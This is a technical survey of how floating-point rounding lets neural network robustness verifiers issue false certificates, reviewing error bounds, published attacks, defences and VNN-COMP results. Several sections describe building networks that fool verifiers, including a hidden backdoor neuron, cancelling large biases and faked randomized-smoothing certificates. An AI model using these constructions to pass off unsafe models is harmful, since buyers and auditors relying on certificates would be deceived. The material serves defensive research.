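# Floating-Point, Nondeterministic and Quantized Execution: The Gap Between Verified and Deployed Neural Networks

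## Rounding in the network's execution

A neural network verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network has some property for every input in a region. A typical property is that no small change to an image alters the class the network gives it. If the proof succeeds, the verifier issues a certificate, which is a claim that the property holds. Most verifiers reason about the real-arithmetic model, the network as a mathematical function computed without rounding. The network that people use normally runs in floating-point arithmetic, which keeps only a limited number of digits of each number, so a certificate that is true of the model can be false in use.

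Most of a neural network's computation consists of dot products. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. These sums are exact in real arithmetic, but a computer stores every number in a fixed number of bits, so it rounds after nearly every multiplication and addition. The deployed network (the function a particular machine computes) therefore differs slightly from the real-arithmetic model that a verifier analyzes. The difference usually goes unnoticed, but a certificate covers every input in a region, so it is false if rounding puts even one of them on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

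### How far a dot product can drift

Numerical analysts describe rounding with a simple rule, the standard model. For an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two floating-point numbers a and b,

fl(a op b) = (a op b)(1 + δ), where |δ| ≤ u.

Here fl(·) is the result the machine returns, and u, the unit roundoff, is the largest relative error that one correctly rounded operation can make. Its value depends only on how many significant bits the format keeps. Float32 keeps 24, which gives u = 2⁻²⁴, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Of the two 16-bit formats, float16 keeps 11 and bfloat16, which Google uses in its AI chips, keeps only 8, because it uses more of its bits to cover the same range of magnitudes as float32.

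The textbook rule fails when a result overflows, and it needs a small additive error term for results very close to zero. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found that TensorFlow replaces such tiny float32 results with zero, and that users have no supported way to turn this off. The textbook rule leaves out the resulting error, which is only around 10⁻³⁸ per operation.

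One δ is nothing to worry about. A dot product of n terms collects many of them. *TAO* (2025), a paper on checking floating-point runs of neural networks, sets out the derivation for a plain left-to-right sum, and it carries over directly. Each product w_i x_i picks up one factor (1 + δ) from its own multiplication and another from every addition it later passes through. The earliest terms pass through the most additions, so they carry n factors. A standard lemma limits how far a product of n such factors can stray from 1: at most γ_n = nu/(1 − nu), as long as nu is below 1. Adding this up over all the terms gives

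|computed sum − exact sum| ≤ γ_n Σ|w_i x_i|.

Higham (2022) points out in *Numerical stability of algorithms at extreme scale and low precisions* that the bound holds for any order of summation, which is useful because the order varies between implementations.

This example uses n = 1000, a fairly ordinary layer width. The last column assumes that the hardware keeps the running total in float32 even when the inputs are 16-bit.

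| Format of the inputs | u | nu | γ_n | Bound with a float32 running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.00006 | 0.00006 | 0.00006 |
| float16 | 4.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.0010 |
| bfloat16 | 3.9 × 10⁻³ | 3.9 | none (nu > 1) | 0.0079 |

In float32 the error is at most 0.006% of Σ|w_i x_i|. In float16 the bound is 95% of that quantity, which is almost uninformative because the exact sum cannot exceed Σ|w_i x_i| anyway. In bfloat16 the lemma does not apply. Murray uses a variant, (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, that is defined for every n, but here it gives a bound of about 48 times Σ|w_i x_i|, which is valid but vacuous. In the lecture slides *Numerical Stability of Algorithms*, Higham gives the lengths at which nu reaches 1 as 2048 terms in float16 and 256 in bfloat16, but notes that deep learning still uses half precision successfully.

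The last column explains much of this. *Mixed precision accumulation for neural network inference guided by componentwise forward error analysis* (El Arar, Filip and colleagues, 2025) describes how systems commonly store weights and activations in low precision but accumulate the sum in high precision, partly because specialised hardware can do this with little or no loss of speed. Google's TPUs have done so with bfloat16 inputs since 2016, and NVIDIA's V100 with float16 inputs since 2017. For such hardware, Higham gives an error constant of about 2u_low + n·u_high, where u_low belongs to the 16-bit format and u_high to float32. The first term accounts for rounding the two inputs to 16 bits, and the second for the additions. Even with 1000 terms in the sum, the additions contribute little to the error constant. A bfloat16 network may therefore have a usable error bound or none at all, depending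 on the accumulator's precision, which the format's name does not specify.

Splitting the sum into blocks also tightens the error bound. If a library adds 1000 products as 40 blocks of 25 and then adds the 40 subtotals, each product goes through at most 63 additions, and γ_64 replaces γ_1000. The constant is then 0.03 in float16 and 0.33 in bfloat16, even without a float32 accumulator.

These are worst cases. Rounding errors usually have mixed signs and partly cancel. Higham shows that if each error has mean zero given the ones before it, the total error grows with √n instead of n, with high probability. For 1000 terms in bfloat16, this would mean an error of roughly 0.12. But the mean-zero assumption can fail. In *half precision arithmetic fp16 versus bfloat16*, Higham (2018) summed the harmonic series 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … in several formats. The series grows without limit, but each computed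 total eventually stops changing because the next term is too small to affect it. A reader who reran the bfloat16 sum got 5.0625 after 65 terms, where the exact value is about 4.76. This 6% error is about a fifth of what the worst-case bound allows. Probabilistic bounds are also of limited use when someone chooses the input deliberately.

The bound also depends on how much the products cancel, because it scales with the sum of their absolute values, and the result may be far smaller than that sum. El Arar and colleagues express this with a condition number, κ = Σ|w_i x_i| / |Σ w_i x_i|. The relative error of the result is at most κ times γ_n. If the absolute values of a thousand products add up to 1000, but the products nearly cancel and sum to 1, then κ is 1000 and the float32 result could be wrong by up to 6%.

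Rounding errors carry over from one layer to the next. In the analysis by El Arar and colleagues, the relative error of a neuron's sum is at most κ times the layer's fresh rounding error plus the worst error inherited from the previous layer, ignoring a small cross term. The ReLU activation, which outputs its input if positive and zero otherwise, adds no rounding error. The condition number κ varies widely between neurons in the same layer, so a single neuron whose terms nearly cancel can dominate the error. Anyone who can choose the weights can create such a neuron deliberately.

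### When the drift breaks a certificate

The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of a competing class. The prediction stands while every margin is positive. Suppose a verifier has proved that in real arithmetic some margin is at least s for every input within distance ε of a given image. For the deployed network to prefer the competing class somewhere in that region, rounding has to push the margin down by at least s. A false certificate therefore needs a rounding error larger than the slack left in the proof. Turned around, if E bounds the rounding error in the margin over the whole region and s is greater than E, the certificate survives. (E has to cover both scores. The machine rounds them separately, so their errors need not cancel.)

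Whether s is comfortably large depends partly on the kind of verifier. A complete verifier either proves the property or returns an input that violates it. Its answers are exact in principle, so it will certify an image even if its region stops just short of the decision boundary. An incomplete verifier uses overestimates, so it fails to certify some of these close cases, and every certificate it does issue has some unreported slack.

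Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, consider any continuous network that classifies at least one input robustly as some class and does not put every input in that class. They prove that for any positive number, there is an input whose worst-case margin over its region is positive but below that number. This follows from continuity, because the worst-case margin is positive at one input and negative at another and so must take every value in between. Their two attacks build on this result. The first leaves the network unchanged and searches for inputs whose worst-case margin is barely positive, while the second also lets the attacker choose the weights.

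### Searching for images at the edge of a proof

The first attack targeted MIPVerify, a complete verifier. MIPVerify expresses the robustness question as a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and some variables that must be whole numbers, and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. Gurobi minimises the margin over all perturbations that change each pixel by at most ε. If the minimum is positive, MIPVerify declares the image robust. Otherwise, the image that attains the minimum is adversarial.

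Jia and Rinard used adversarial training to make two small networks robust, one trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and the other on CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Each network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers. MIPVerify proved robustness for 94.63% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.1 and 44.73% of CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 2/255. Jia and Rinard then ran the same weights through five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, two on the CPU and three on an NVIDIA GPU. One of the GPU implementations uses the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but has a larger numerical error.

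Two observations made the search feasible. Changing a single pixel by less than a millionth made the network's scores jump erratically, even though no ReLU switched on or off. In real arithmetic the scores would have changed linearly, so the jumps came entirely from rounding. The five implementations also disagreed as early as the first layer, so each needed its own adversarial image.

The search has three steps.

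1. Start from a test image that MIPVerify certifies and darken it by multiplying every pixel by a factor α. Use binary search to find a factor at which MIPVerify still certifies the image but at which reducing α by less than 10⁻⁷ makes it stop. The resulting image sits at the edge of provable robustness.
2. Find the weakest point of that image's region. This uses the verifier against itself: ask whether the margin stays above a threshold τ everywhere, and narrow τ down to within 10⁻⁷. Just above the true minimum the answer is no, and MIPVerify hands over the offending image as evidence.
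3. Take that image and add random noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel, one patch at a time, keeping any change that lowers the deployed margin and never leaving the permitted region. Repeat for 1000 rounds, then check whether the class has changed.

The experiment covered 32 images per dataset because the verifier was slow. Across two datasets and five implementations, the attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases.

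| Implementation | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, cuDNN implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, cuDNN Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Every implementation failed at least once on each dataset. Winograd failed by far the most often, in 32 of its 64 cases, as expected from its larger error.

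The 238 failures are weaker evidence of safety than they look. Jia and Rinard attribute them to solver timeouts and to differences between the solver's arithmetic and the implementation's, both of which left step 2 with an image that was not very close to the boundary. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases where the deployed margin after step 2 was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. In 18 of those, the network already misclassified the image from step 2 before any noise was added. A faster solver would presumably have raised the number of successes. However, these images were deliberately darkened to within one part in ten million of a verifier's limit, and an ordinary test image is very rarely that close by chance.

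Gurobi also computes in floating point, so rounding inside the verifier may have contributed to some of the 82 false certificates. The experiment does not separate this effect from that of rounding in the network's execution. Rounding in the verifier is a different fault with its own attacks, such as those in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), which exploit errors in computed certified radii.

The attack failed against the incomplete verifier CROWN, which bounds each neuron's output with linear functions. CROWN certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, while MIPVerify certified all the images in both sets. CROWN's overestimates exceeded the small margin that the attack depends on.

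### Weights chosen by the attacker

That protection disappears once the attacker supplies the network. This could plausibly happen if a company runs a verifier on a model from an outside supplier and accepts the model only if it passes.

Jia and Rinard built a small network for this purpose. It passes a 13 × 13 image through one convolution, two layers of 16 neurons, and a single neuron u. The two final scores are the output of u and the constant 10⁻⁷. The weights are random, but Jia and Rinard set the biases so that every ReLU before u stays switched on for all inputs in the region, which makes the network up to that point a linear function. They then gave u the largest bias at which, in real arithmetic, it never switches on, so the input to u is exactly zero at the worst corner of the region.

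CROWN proves that the neurons before u are always on and that u is always off, so the scores are 0 and 10⁻⁷, the second class wins everywhere, and the network counts as robust. In the deployed network, the input to u at the worst corner is zero plus a rounding error. If that error exceeds 10⁻⁷, u's output exceeds the second score and the class changes. Jia and Rinard started from the worst corner and added random noise as before, but with 10,000 rounds, and found adversarial inputs for all five implementations.

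The trick exploits a shortcut that verifiers commonly take for speed. When a ReLU is always on, it passes its input through unchanged, so the verifier can multiply the weight matrices on either side of it into one. The merged layer computes the same function in real arithmetic, but the deployed network still computes each layer separately in floating point and rounds at each one.

A score gap of 10⁻⁷ would look odd to anyone who inspected the model. Jia and Rinard show how to disguise it by multiplying both scores by 10⁷ and clipping them between −2 and 2. The certified scores become 0 and 1, which look normal, and the rounding noise grows to the same scale. Seven layers that each multiply by 10 have the same effect, so the factor of 10⁷ need not appear in the file.

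### Counterexamples to a formally verified certifier

Murray chose a harder target, a certifier that Tobler, Syeda and Murray published in 2025 with a machine-checked proof of its correctness. The certifier computes in exact rational numbers, so it makes no rounding errors, and any false certificate must come from the network's execution.

The method is also far more conservative than MIPVerify. It relies on a Lipschitz constant L, which guarantees that moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. To certify an input x at radius ε, the certifier checks that the margin at x is greater than L·ε. Because L has to hold over the whole input space, it usually overstates how fast the margin changes near any particular image, often by a lot. It was reasonable to hope that this overstatement would absorb the rounding.

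On the naturally trained float32 models for MNIST, Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, it absorbs nearly all of it. Murray's search starts from a test image and uses DeepFool, a standard attack, to find a nearby input with a different class. It then searches along the line between the two for a point x that the certifier accepts, together with a point x′ within the certified radius that the deployed network classifies differently. Finally, it moves x outwards to make the radius as large as possible. The search produced 30 counterexamples for each model, and all of them passed a separate check in exact arithmetic, but their radii ranged from about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶. Murray found no false certificates at the radii people use to certify these models, which are 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141.

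If the true margin falls at rate g < L between x and x′, a certificate at radius ε has hidden slack of at least (L − g)·ε. Rounding error does not shrink with ε, so at a small enough radius it exceeds that slack and counterexamples appear. At ε = 0.3, the same network has 150,000 times as much hidden slack as at ε = 2 × 10⁻⁶. Because rounding error depends on the format's precision, counterexamples appear at much smaller radii in float64 and extend to larger radii in float16.

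The search can miss things, so finding nothing at the standard radius does not prove that nothing is there. A certifier by Murray, described in a later section, settles the question for most of the images by adding a rounding bound to the check.

Murray then gave every neuron in the MNIST model's last hidden layer a bias of one million, and used a second set of biases at the output layer to subtract the effect. In real arithmetic the two cancel, although the large bias also keeps the hidden layer's ReLUs permanently active, so the result is not quite the original function. In float32, neighbouring numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so the hidden layer's outputs are rounded to the nearest sixteenth. The output layer then adds 128 products, each about a million times a weight, and subtracts a number of similar size to the sum to recover a small difference. This is an extreme case of the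 cancellation that the condition number measures. The dot-product bound allows an error in one score of up to about 7.6 times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights.

Biases barely affect the certifier because they shift a neuron's output without changing how fast it responds to the input, so L stays the same. The certifier accepted 9,549 MNIST test images at ε = 0.3, and Murray found counterexamples for 24 of them, about one in 400. With biases of three million on Fashion MNIST and four million on CIFAR-10, the search found counterexamples to 204 and 370 certificates, respectively, at the standard radii.

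These counterexamples are more realistic than the earlier ones. Each search began at an unmodified test image, and the attack rounded every candidate to 8-bit pixel values before checking it, so both images in each pair could come from a camera or a file. The counts are lower bounds, because the attack followed float64 gradients and looked for rounding failures only along that path.

### Verifying a slightly larger radius

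A common response to these rounding problems is to leave a safety margin by verifying the network at a slightly larger radius than needed. Jia and Rinard give the example of verifying at 0.1 and claiming only 0.09999. They reject this as a guarantee, but it is sensible for ordinary networks.

If an input passes a Lipschitz certifier at radius ε + δ, its computed margin is greater than L·(ε + δ). In real arithmetic, the margin anywhere within ε is therefore more than L·δ, apart from the rounding error in the margin computed at the centre. The extra radius is enough whenever L·δ is larger than the sum of the rounding errors at the centre and at the attacked point. On Murray's naturally trained float32 models, rounding produced counterexamples only at radii of up to about two millionths. A δ of one per cent of the standard radius is hundreds of times larger than that, even on CIFAR-10, where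 the standard radius is smallest. The counterexamples do not prove that such a δ is enough, but it would be surprising if it were not.

The argument is looser for a complete verifier like MIPVerify. Verifying at a larger radius shows that the decision boundary is further away, but it doesn't directly show that the margin is larger, because that depends on how steeply the margin falls near the boundary. In an ordinary trained network it falls steeply compared with float32 noise, so a modest δ should defeat most attacks like those in the 82 cases. Jia and Rinard argue against the reply without testing it, so their work doesn't show how large a δ would have stopped all 82. A very small δ may not be enough, since the hardest case in which their attack succeeded began with a deployed margin of 3.2 × 10⁻⁴, several hundred times the level at which it always succeeded. They add that the gap between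 the claimed and the true radius can be much larger for some networks, and cite reports of MIPVerify returning "not a number" on pruned ones.

An attacker who chooses the weights, however, can exploit the fact that rounding error depends on the biases while the slack from δ, which is L·δ, does not. For any δ that a user fixes beforehand, an attacker who knows it can look for cancelling biases large enough to make the error exceed this slack. Murray's biased models show how large the error can be. Their certificates failed at the full standard radius, despite all the hidden slack that a global Lipschitz constant leaves at ε = 0.3.

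Inflating L instead of ε has the same problem, because it adds slack in proportion to the radius and rounding error is not proportional to the radius. More fundamentally, Murray points out that the floating-point network is not a Lipschitz function. Its output moves in jumps, which can occur between two almost identical inputs.

Requiring a minimum confidence before accepting a certificate, such as a lead of 0.5 for the winning score, does not help either. The disguised network that Jia and Rinard describe has a certified lead of 1, and rounding still reverses it.

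An attacker who makes rounding coarse enough to defeat a large δ will at some point also spoil predictions on normal images, and a buyer who measures the deployed network's accuracy might notice. It is unclear how much this limits an attack, because neither paper tried to hide the damage from such a test. For someone who trained the network and has checked the size of its weights and biases, adding one per cent to the radius has little downside and is probably sufficient. Proving that it is sufficient requires a rounding bound computed from the network's weights and biases, and a δ large enough that L·δ exceeds that bound.

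## Rounding in the verifier's own arithmetic

A bound on the network's rounding error is only useful if the verifier's own calculations are correct, and most verifiers also compute in floating point. Rounding errors in those calculations can invalidate the proof. The certificate can then be false even for the real-arithmetic model, with some input violating the guarantee even when the network runs in exact arithmetic.

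### A neuron that vanishes inside the solver

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, built a tiny network about which MIPVerify is completely wrong. The construction relies on the fact that float64 keeps only 53 significant bits. Just above ω = 2⁵⁴, neighbouring float64 numbers are 4 apart, so adding 1 to ω has no effect. The order of addition then decides the result:

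(ω − ω) + 1 = 1, but (ω + 1) − ω = 0.

In real arithmetic both are 1.

The network takes a single number x between 0 and 1. Its first neurons produce a value B that equals 1 when x is at most 0.5 and is less than 1 when x is larger. The next neuron, C, computes ωB − ω + 1 and applies a ReLU. For x up to 0.5, this gives ω − ω + 1 = 1. Because ω is so large, even a slight drop in B makes the sum negative and the ReLU outputs 0, so C goes from 1 to 0 almost immediately after x passes 0.5. The two final scores are C and 1 − 2C, with negative values set to zero, so the network picks the first class when C is 1 and the second when C is 0.

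Zombori and colleagues assume that the deployed network adds the bias last, which gives the correct value of 1. MIPVerify passes the sum to a solver and cannot control the order in which the solver adds the terms. If the solver adds 1 to ω first, the 1 is lost to rounding, C is zero everywhere, and the network appears to have only one class.

To test this, Zombori and colleagues drew 500 random values for the parameter that sets how steeply B falls, and combined each with 17 values of ω, from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. For each of these 8,500 networks, they used MIPVerify to check whether any valid x gets a different class from x = 0.75. Every x up to 0.5 does, which is half of the input range, but MIPVerify found no such x for any of the networks, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as the solver.

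They then attached the same kind of neuron to an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 100 units. Here C switches on a backdoor. When the top left pixel is brighter than 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network shifts its prediction by one digit, so that a 3 becomes a 4. That pixel is black in every MNIST image, and the verified radius of 0.1 easily allows a change of this size. Every test image therefore has an adversarial example, so the correct adversarial error is 100%. MIPVerify with Gurobi reported 4.38%, the same as for the network without the backdoor.

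Ordinary attacks, which search for adversarial inputs without proving anything, did much better. Projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that most increases the network's loss, succeeded on over 30% of the images, and the Brendel-Bethge attack on over 90%. Both rates were below 3% on the original network. But Zombori and colleagues found that a more complicated trigger hid the backdoor from both attacks, so a failed attack cannot replace a correct proof.

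The problem also affects verifiers other than MIPVerify, although the evidence for them is preliminary. Neurify certified all 1,000 images on the backdoored network, but its bounds included infinities and "not a number" values, possibly because of a programming error. The verifier nnenum wrongly certified 180 of 980 images and left the rest undecided. RefinePoly wrongly certified 33 of 980, even though it builds on a method whose developers claim floating-point soundness. ReluVal, which computes an interval for each neuron, could process only the small network, and its result there was correct. However, it widens its intervals by a fixed constant to allow for rounding, and Zombori and colleagues expect that an attack designed for ReluVal would work.

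Their defence is to change every weight and bias by a tiny random amount before verification, for example by up to one part in 10⁹. The two copies of ω then leave a remainder with a random sign and a typical size in the millions instead of cancelling, so it no longer matters whether the solver loses the 1. If the remainder is positive, C is strongly on for x up to 0.5 in any order of addition, and the verifier detects the backdoor. If it is negative, C never switches on, which disables the backdoor. The two outcomes are about equally likely.

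This perturbation barely affects an ordinary network. At one part in 10⁹, the original MNIST classifier's accuracy stayed at 98.11% and its adversarial error at 4.38%. For small networks in which the switch survived the perturbation, MIPVerify with Gurobi always gave the correct answer. On a backdoored MNIST network with a working switch, it detected the backdoor for 98.3% of the test images, but for only 75.85% when the perturbation was one part in a thousand. Zombori and colleagues suggest repeating the verification with fresh perturbations, or certifying and using the perturbed network.

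They offer this defence only against their own attack. It works because ω is so large that a relative change of 10⁻⁹ is much larger than the lost 1. An error from smaller numbers could remain after the perturbation, and the method does not bound the solver's rounding error.

### Certified radii that come out too large

Some certifiers compute a safe radius for each input instead of checking a given one. For a linear classifier, which chooses between two classes by the sign of w·x + b, the safe radius is the distance from x to the decision boundary:

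R = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖,

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. In real arithmetic this is the exact limit, with no adversarial examples inside it and some immediately outside. If the computed radius is even slightly too large, it takes in inputs on the wrong side of the boundary.

The attack in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* searches for these inputs by moving from x straight towards the boundary by the computed radius and then trying many neighbouring floating-point values. Checking whether an input lies within the radius requires computing the length of the perturbation, which also involves rounding, so the paper uses two threat models. In the weak model, an attack succeeds if ordinary floating-point software computes a length no greater than the certified radius. In the strong model, a guaranteed upper bound on the true length must be no greater than the radius, so an attack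 cannot succeed because the length was underestimated.

| Target | Weak model | Strong model |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% | about 5% |
| Linear classifiers trained on pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% | up to 0.16% |
| β-CROWN, network with one hidden neuron | 2.6% | – |
| Mixed-integer verifier, ordinary network with 100 hidden neurons | 15.83% | – |
| Mixed-integer verifier, same size, hidden-layer weights forced to be positive | 60.76% | – |

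The rate for random classifiers levels off near 50% because the computed radius is too large about half the time, and the attack can only work in those cases. The MNIST classifiers are linear support vector machines. The attack succeeded at least once on 44 of the 45 in the weak model and on 11 of them in the strong model. In one example, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the perturbation was shorter by one unit in the last digit.

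The networks were tested only under the weak model. For each image, the attack moved towards another class in steps of 10⁻⁵ until the prediction changed, measured the distance, and checked whether the verifier certified that distance as safe. β-CROWN, a later version of CROWN that adds a search over cases, wrongly did so for 53 of 2,078 images. The mixed-integer verifier, which uses Gurobi, did so for 1,531 of 9,671 images on the ordinary network. These results are more worrying than Jia and Rinard's because the test images were unmodified rather than darkened. But rounding in the network's prediction and in the measured distance may have contributed, so not every successful attack shows that the verifier's proof was wrong.

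A small safety margin would stop most of these attacks, but here too no fixed margin is always enough. When the inputs and a bias are in the billions and the weights are a few billionths, the error in the computed radius can reach about 1,000.

### When the noise gives the image away

Randomized smoothing can certify much larger image classifiers than most other methods. It turns a classifier F into a smoothed classifier, which adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs F on each noisy copy and returns the most common class. Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ and the winning class has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then the smoothed classifier returns the same class for every image within a Euclidean distance of

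R = σ Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. In practice p comes from a sample, typically of 100,000 noisy copies, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, usually set at 0.1%.

The proof allows F to be any function because it relies only on the noise. Two nearby images produce noisy copies with heavily overlapping distributions, so F cannot treat the two sets of copies very differently. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that this overlap can largely disappear on a computer. When a program adds noise to a pixel value a, it rounds the result, so only certain numbers can come out, and a determines which ones. A classifier can exploit this by subtracting a from a noisy value, adding it back, and checking whether it gets the same number, as it always would in real arithmetic.

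Voráček and Hein tried this check with a = 210/255 and σ = 0.5. Practically all noisy copies of a passed, but only 46% of the noisy copies of 0 did. The smoothed classifier therefore assigns a and 0 to different classes. With 100,000 samples, the lower bound on p at a is about 0.994. This gives a certified radius of 0.5 × 2.52 = 1.26, which wrongly covers 0, since 0 is only 0.82 away from a.

The effect is much stronger for whole images. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. For most images, Voráček and Hein can find a second image that differs by at most 2/255 in each value, and for which a noisy value from the first image has at most a 99% chance of being possible. If this holds for half of the values, the chance that an entire noisy copy of the first image is possible for the second is at most 0.99¹⁵³⁶, or about 2 × 10⁻⁷. Even among 100,000 noisy copies of the first image, the second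 could probably have produced none, so the vote at one image reveals almost nothing about the other.

Voráček and Hein used this to construct a classifier with a certified radius of 3 at 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, each of which has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They warn that a company could fake certificates on a known test set this way.

*Getting a-Round Guarantees* also reports an attack on randomized smoothing that succeeded up to 21.11% of the time. Sampling error probably explains much of that rate, because the certificates were based on only 100 noisy copies of each input. With 10,000 copies and the same noise level, the rate was 4.79%.

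The repair by Voráček and Hein avoids adding noise in floating point. Image pixels are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the repaired method defines the noisy pixel as a whole number too, from a somewhat wider range. A program can compute the probability of each possible value in advance to any accuracy. To draw a noisy pixel, the program generates a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding value. Drawing the pixel this way requires only a source of fair random bits.

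The repair adds little time to image certification if the same noise is reused for all images. When Voráček and Hein did this on CIFAR-10, the time per image rose from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds, compared with 31.70 seconds when they drew fresh noise for each image. On ImageNet, whose images are much larger, fresh noise raised the time from 8.65 to 129 seconds. Reusing noise keeps each certificate valid, but if one fails by chance, others are more likely to fail too. Certified accuracy hardly changed on the ordinary classifiers they tested, which suggests that the fault matters mainly when someone designs a classifier to exploit it. In the example above, the repair shrinks the certified radius to 0.6, so the certified region no longer reaches 0.

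Because the proof works for any F, a repaired certificate also accounts for rounding inside the network. This advantage is unusual, but it holds only if the deployed network computes the same function as the one that classified the noisy copies.

### Making the verifier's arithmetic safe

Most verifiers reason from the weights and need safeguards against rounding error in their own calculations. The simplest is directed rounding, which standard floating-point hardware supports. The verifier replaces each number with an interval, rounding the lower end down and the upper end up, so the interval always contains the exact result. For the neuron in Zombori and colleagues' network, with ω = 2⁵⁴, ω + 1 becomes the interval from ω to ω + 4. Subtracting ω leaves the interval from 0 to 4, which contains the correct value, 1. The verifier can no longer prove that C is off, so it does not issue the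 false certificate.

Interval arithmetic requires computing roughly twice as many numbers, and its bounds are less precise because intervals widen with every operation. The verifier may therefore fail to certify inputs that are safe. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* recommends this defence and proves it sound for any radius formula whose operations all have such interval versions. In its experiments on random linear classifiers, the defence reduced the attack's success rate to 0% in both threat models. The paper leaves applying the method to neural network verifiers to future work.

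Verifiers like MIPVerify need something more, because a solver does the arithmetic for them. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, describe a way to get a guaranteed bound from a solver's approximate answer. Suppose the solver minimises c·x subject to Ax ≥ b, with each x_i between known limits l_i and u_i. Besides its solution, the solver can return a multiplier for each constraint, and these form a vector y. After setting any negative multipliers to zero, let r = c − Aᵀy. Every permitted x then satisfies

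c·x = y·(Ax) + r·x ≥ y·b + Σ min(r_i l_i, r_i u_i).

This lower bound is valid however badly the solver rounded, though poor multipliers make it weaker. The verifier only has to evaluate the right-hand side with directed rounding, which usually takes far less time than solving the original problem. The method needs finite limits on the variables, which are normally available because the input region is bounded.

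A mixed-integer problem takes more work because the solver splits it into branches, for example one with a ReLU on and one with it off, and discards each branch once its bound is good enough. Each discarded branch needs its own safe bound, because checking only the final answer would miss a branch that the solver wrongly discarded.

Exact rational arithmetic, as in the certifier by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, works because every finite floating-point number is a fraction, and adding or multiplying fractions gives another fraction. But the numbers keep getting longer. Multiplying a float32 input by ten float32 weights, one per layer, can produce a number with 264 significant bits, and sums of such products can need more. This growth is manageable for a Lipschitz certifier, which computes its constant once per network and then does a short calculation for each input. It is much harder to manage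 for a verifier that must solve thousands of optimisation problems. Exact arithmetic also doesn't prevent ordinary programming errors, which is why the machine-checked proof of this certifier matters.

A fourth option is to let the verifier search in fast floating point but have it output a proof that a separate program checks. The proof lists the branches and gives multipliers for each one, much like the vector y above. The checker confirms that the branches cover every case and recomputes the bounds in exact arithmetic. If rounding errors made the proof invalid, the checker rejects it, so users need to trust only the checker, which can be small. But the proof grows with the number of branches, and the checker has to go through all of them.

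### Testing verifiers for soundness

Without such proofs, researchers have to look for wrong answers. A claim that a property fails is easy to check by running the counterexample, but a claim that it holds is hard to refute if nobody knows the right answer. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Testing Neural Network Verifiers*, give an example from the 2023 VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. The verifier Marabou reported every property in one benchmark as proved. No other entrant could refute this, and the results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver.

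Zhou and colleagues therefore train networks to have known counterexamples. They choose a random input and a second point near the edge of the region around it, then train the network to misclassify the second point but resist attacks everywhere else in the region. They keep a counterexample only if strong attacks fail to find it, because many verifiers try an attack first and skip the proof if it succeeds. The resulting benchmark has 26 networks and 206 hidden counterexamples.

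The benchmark exposed false proofs in three well-known verifiers. α,β-CROWN, which won VNN-COMP in 2025 and 2026, and NeuralSAT rely on the same library for their bounds, and both failed on two networks that use average pooling, a layer that averages neighbouring values. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 19 of 20 cases with hidden counterexamples on two vision transformers, and all 10 on another network. Zhou and colleagues attribute these failures to programming bugs. The networks are trained with a target margin of 0.01 in favour of the wrong class at each hidden counterexample, far more than the error float32 rounding normally produces in networks this small. The benchmark is therefore a poor test for rounding errors, though it is a good one for bugs.

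Another VNN-COMP benchmark, SAT ReLU, leaves less room for error. It encodes 100 logical formulas, half of them satisfiable, as networks, so the correct answers are known. A counterexample must make one output at most zero, but that output is positive unless every input is exactly 0 or 1. By continuity, the output is exactly zero at a valid counterexample, so the slightest upward error could hide the counterexample.

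VNN-COMP gives 10 points for a correct answer and takes away 150 for a wrong one. If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a counterexample, which the organisers run in ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for executing networks. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that some counterexamples worked on one machine but not on another because of rounding. The organisers scored the competition twice, first without any tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to 10⁻⁶.

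*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a general tolerance changes the property being checked, so one tool can correctly prove the original property while another finds a counterexample to the looser version. The 2026 rules therefore require a counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted region. If its output misses the required condition by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that found it still gets full points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a tool that claimed a proof.

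The table shows the wrong results in the main track for tools that took part in both years. A dash means the organisers listed none.

| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance 10⁻⁶ | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | – | 19 | – |
| PyRAT | – | 2 | – |
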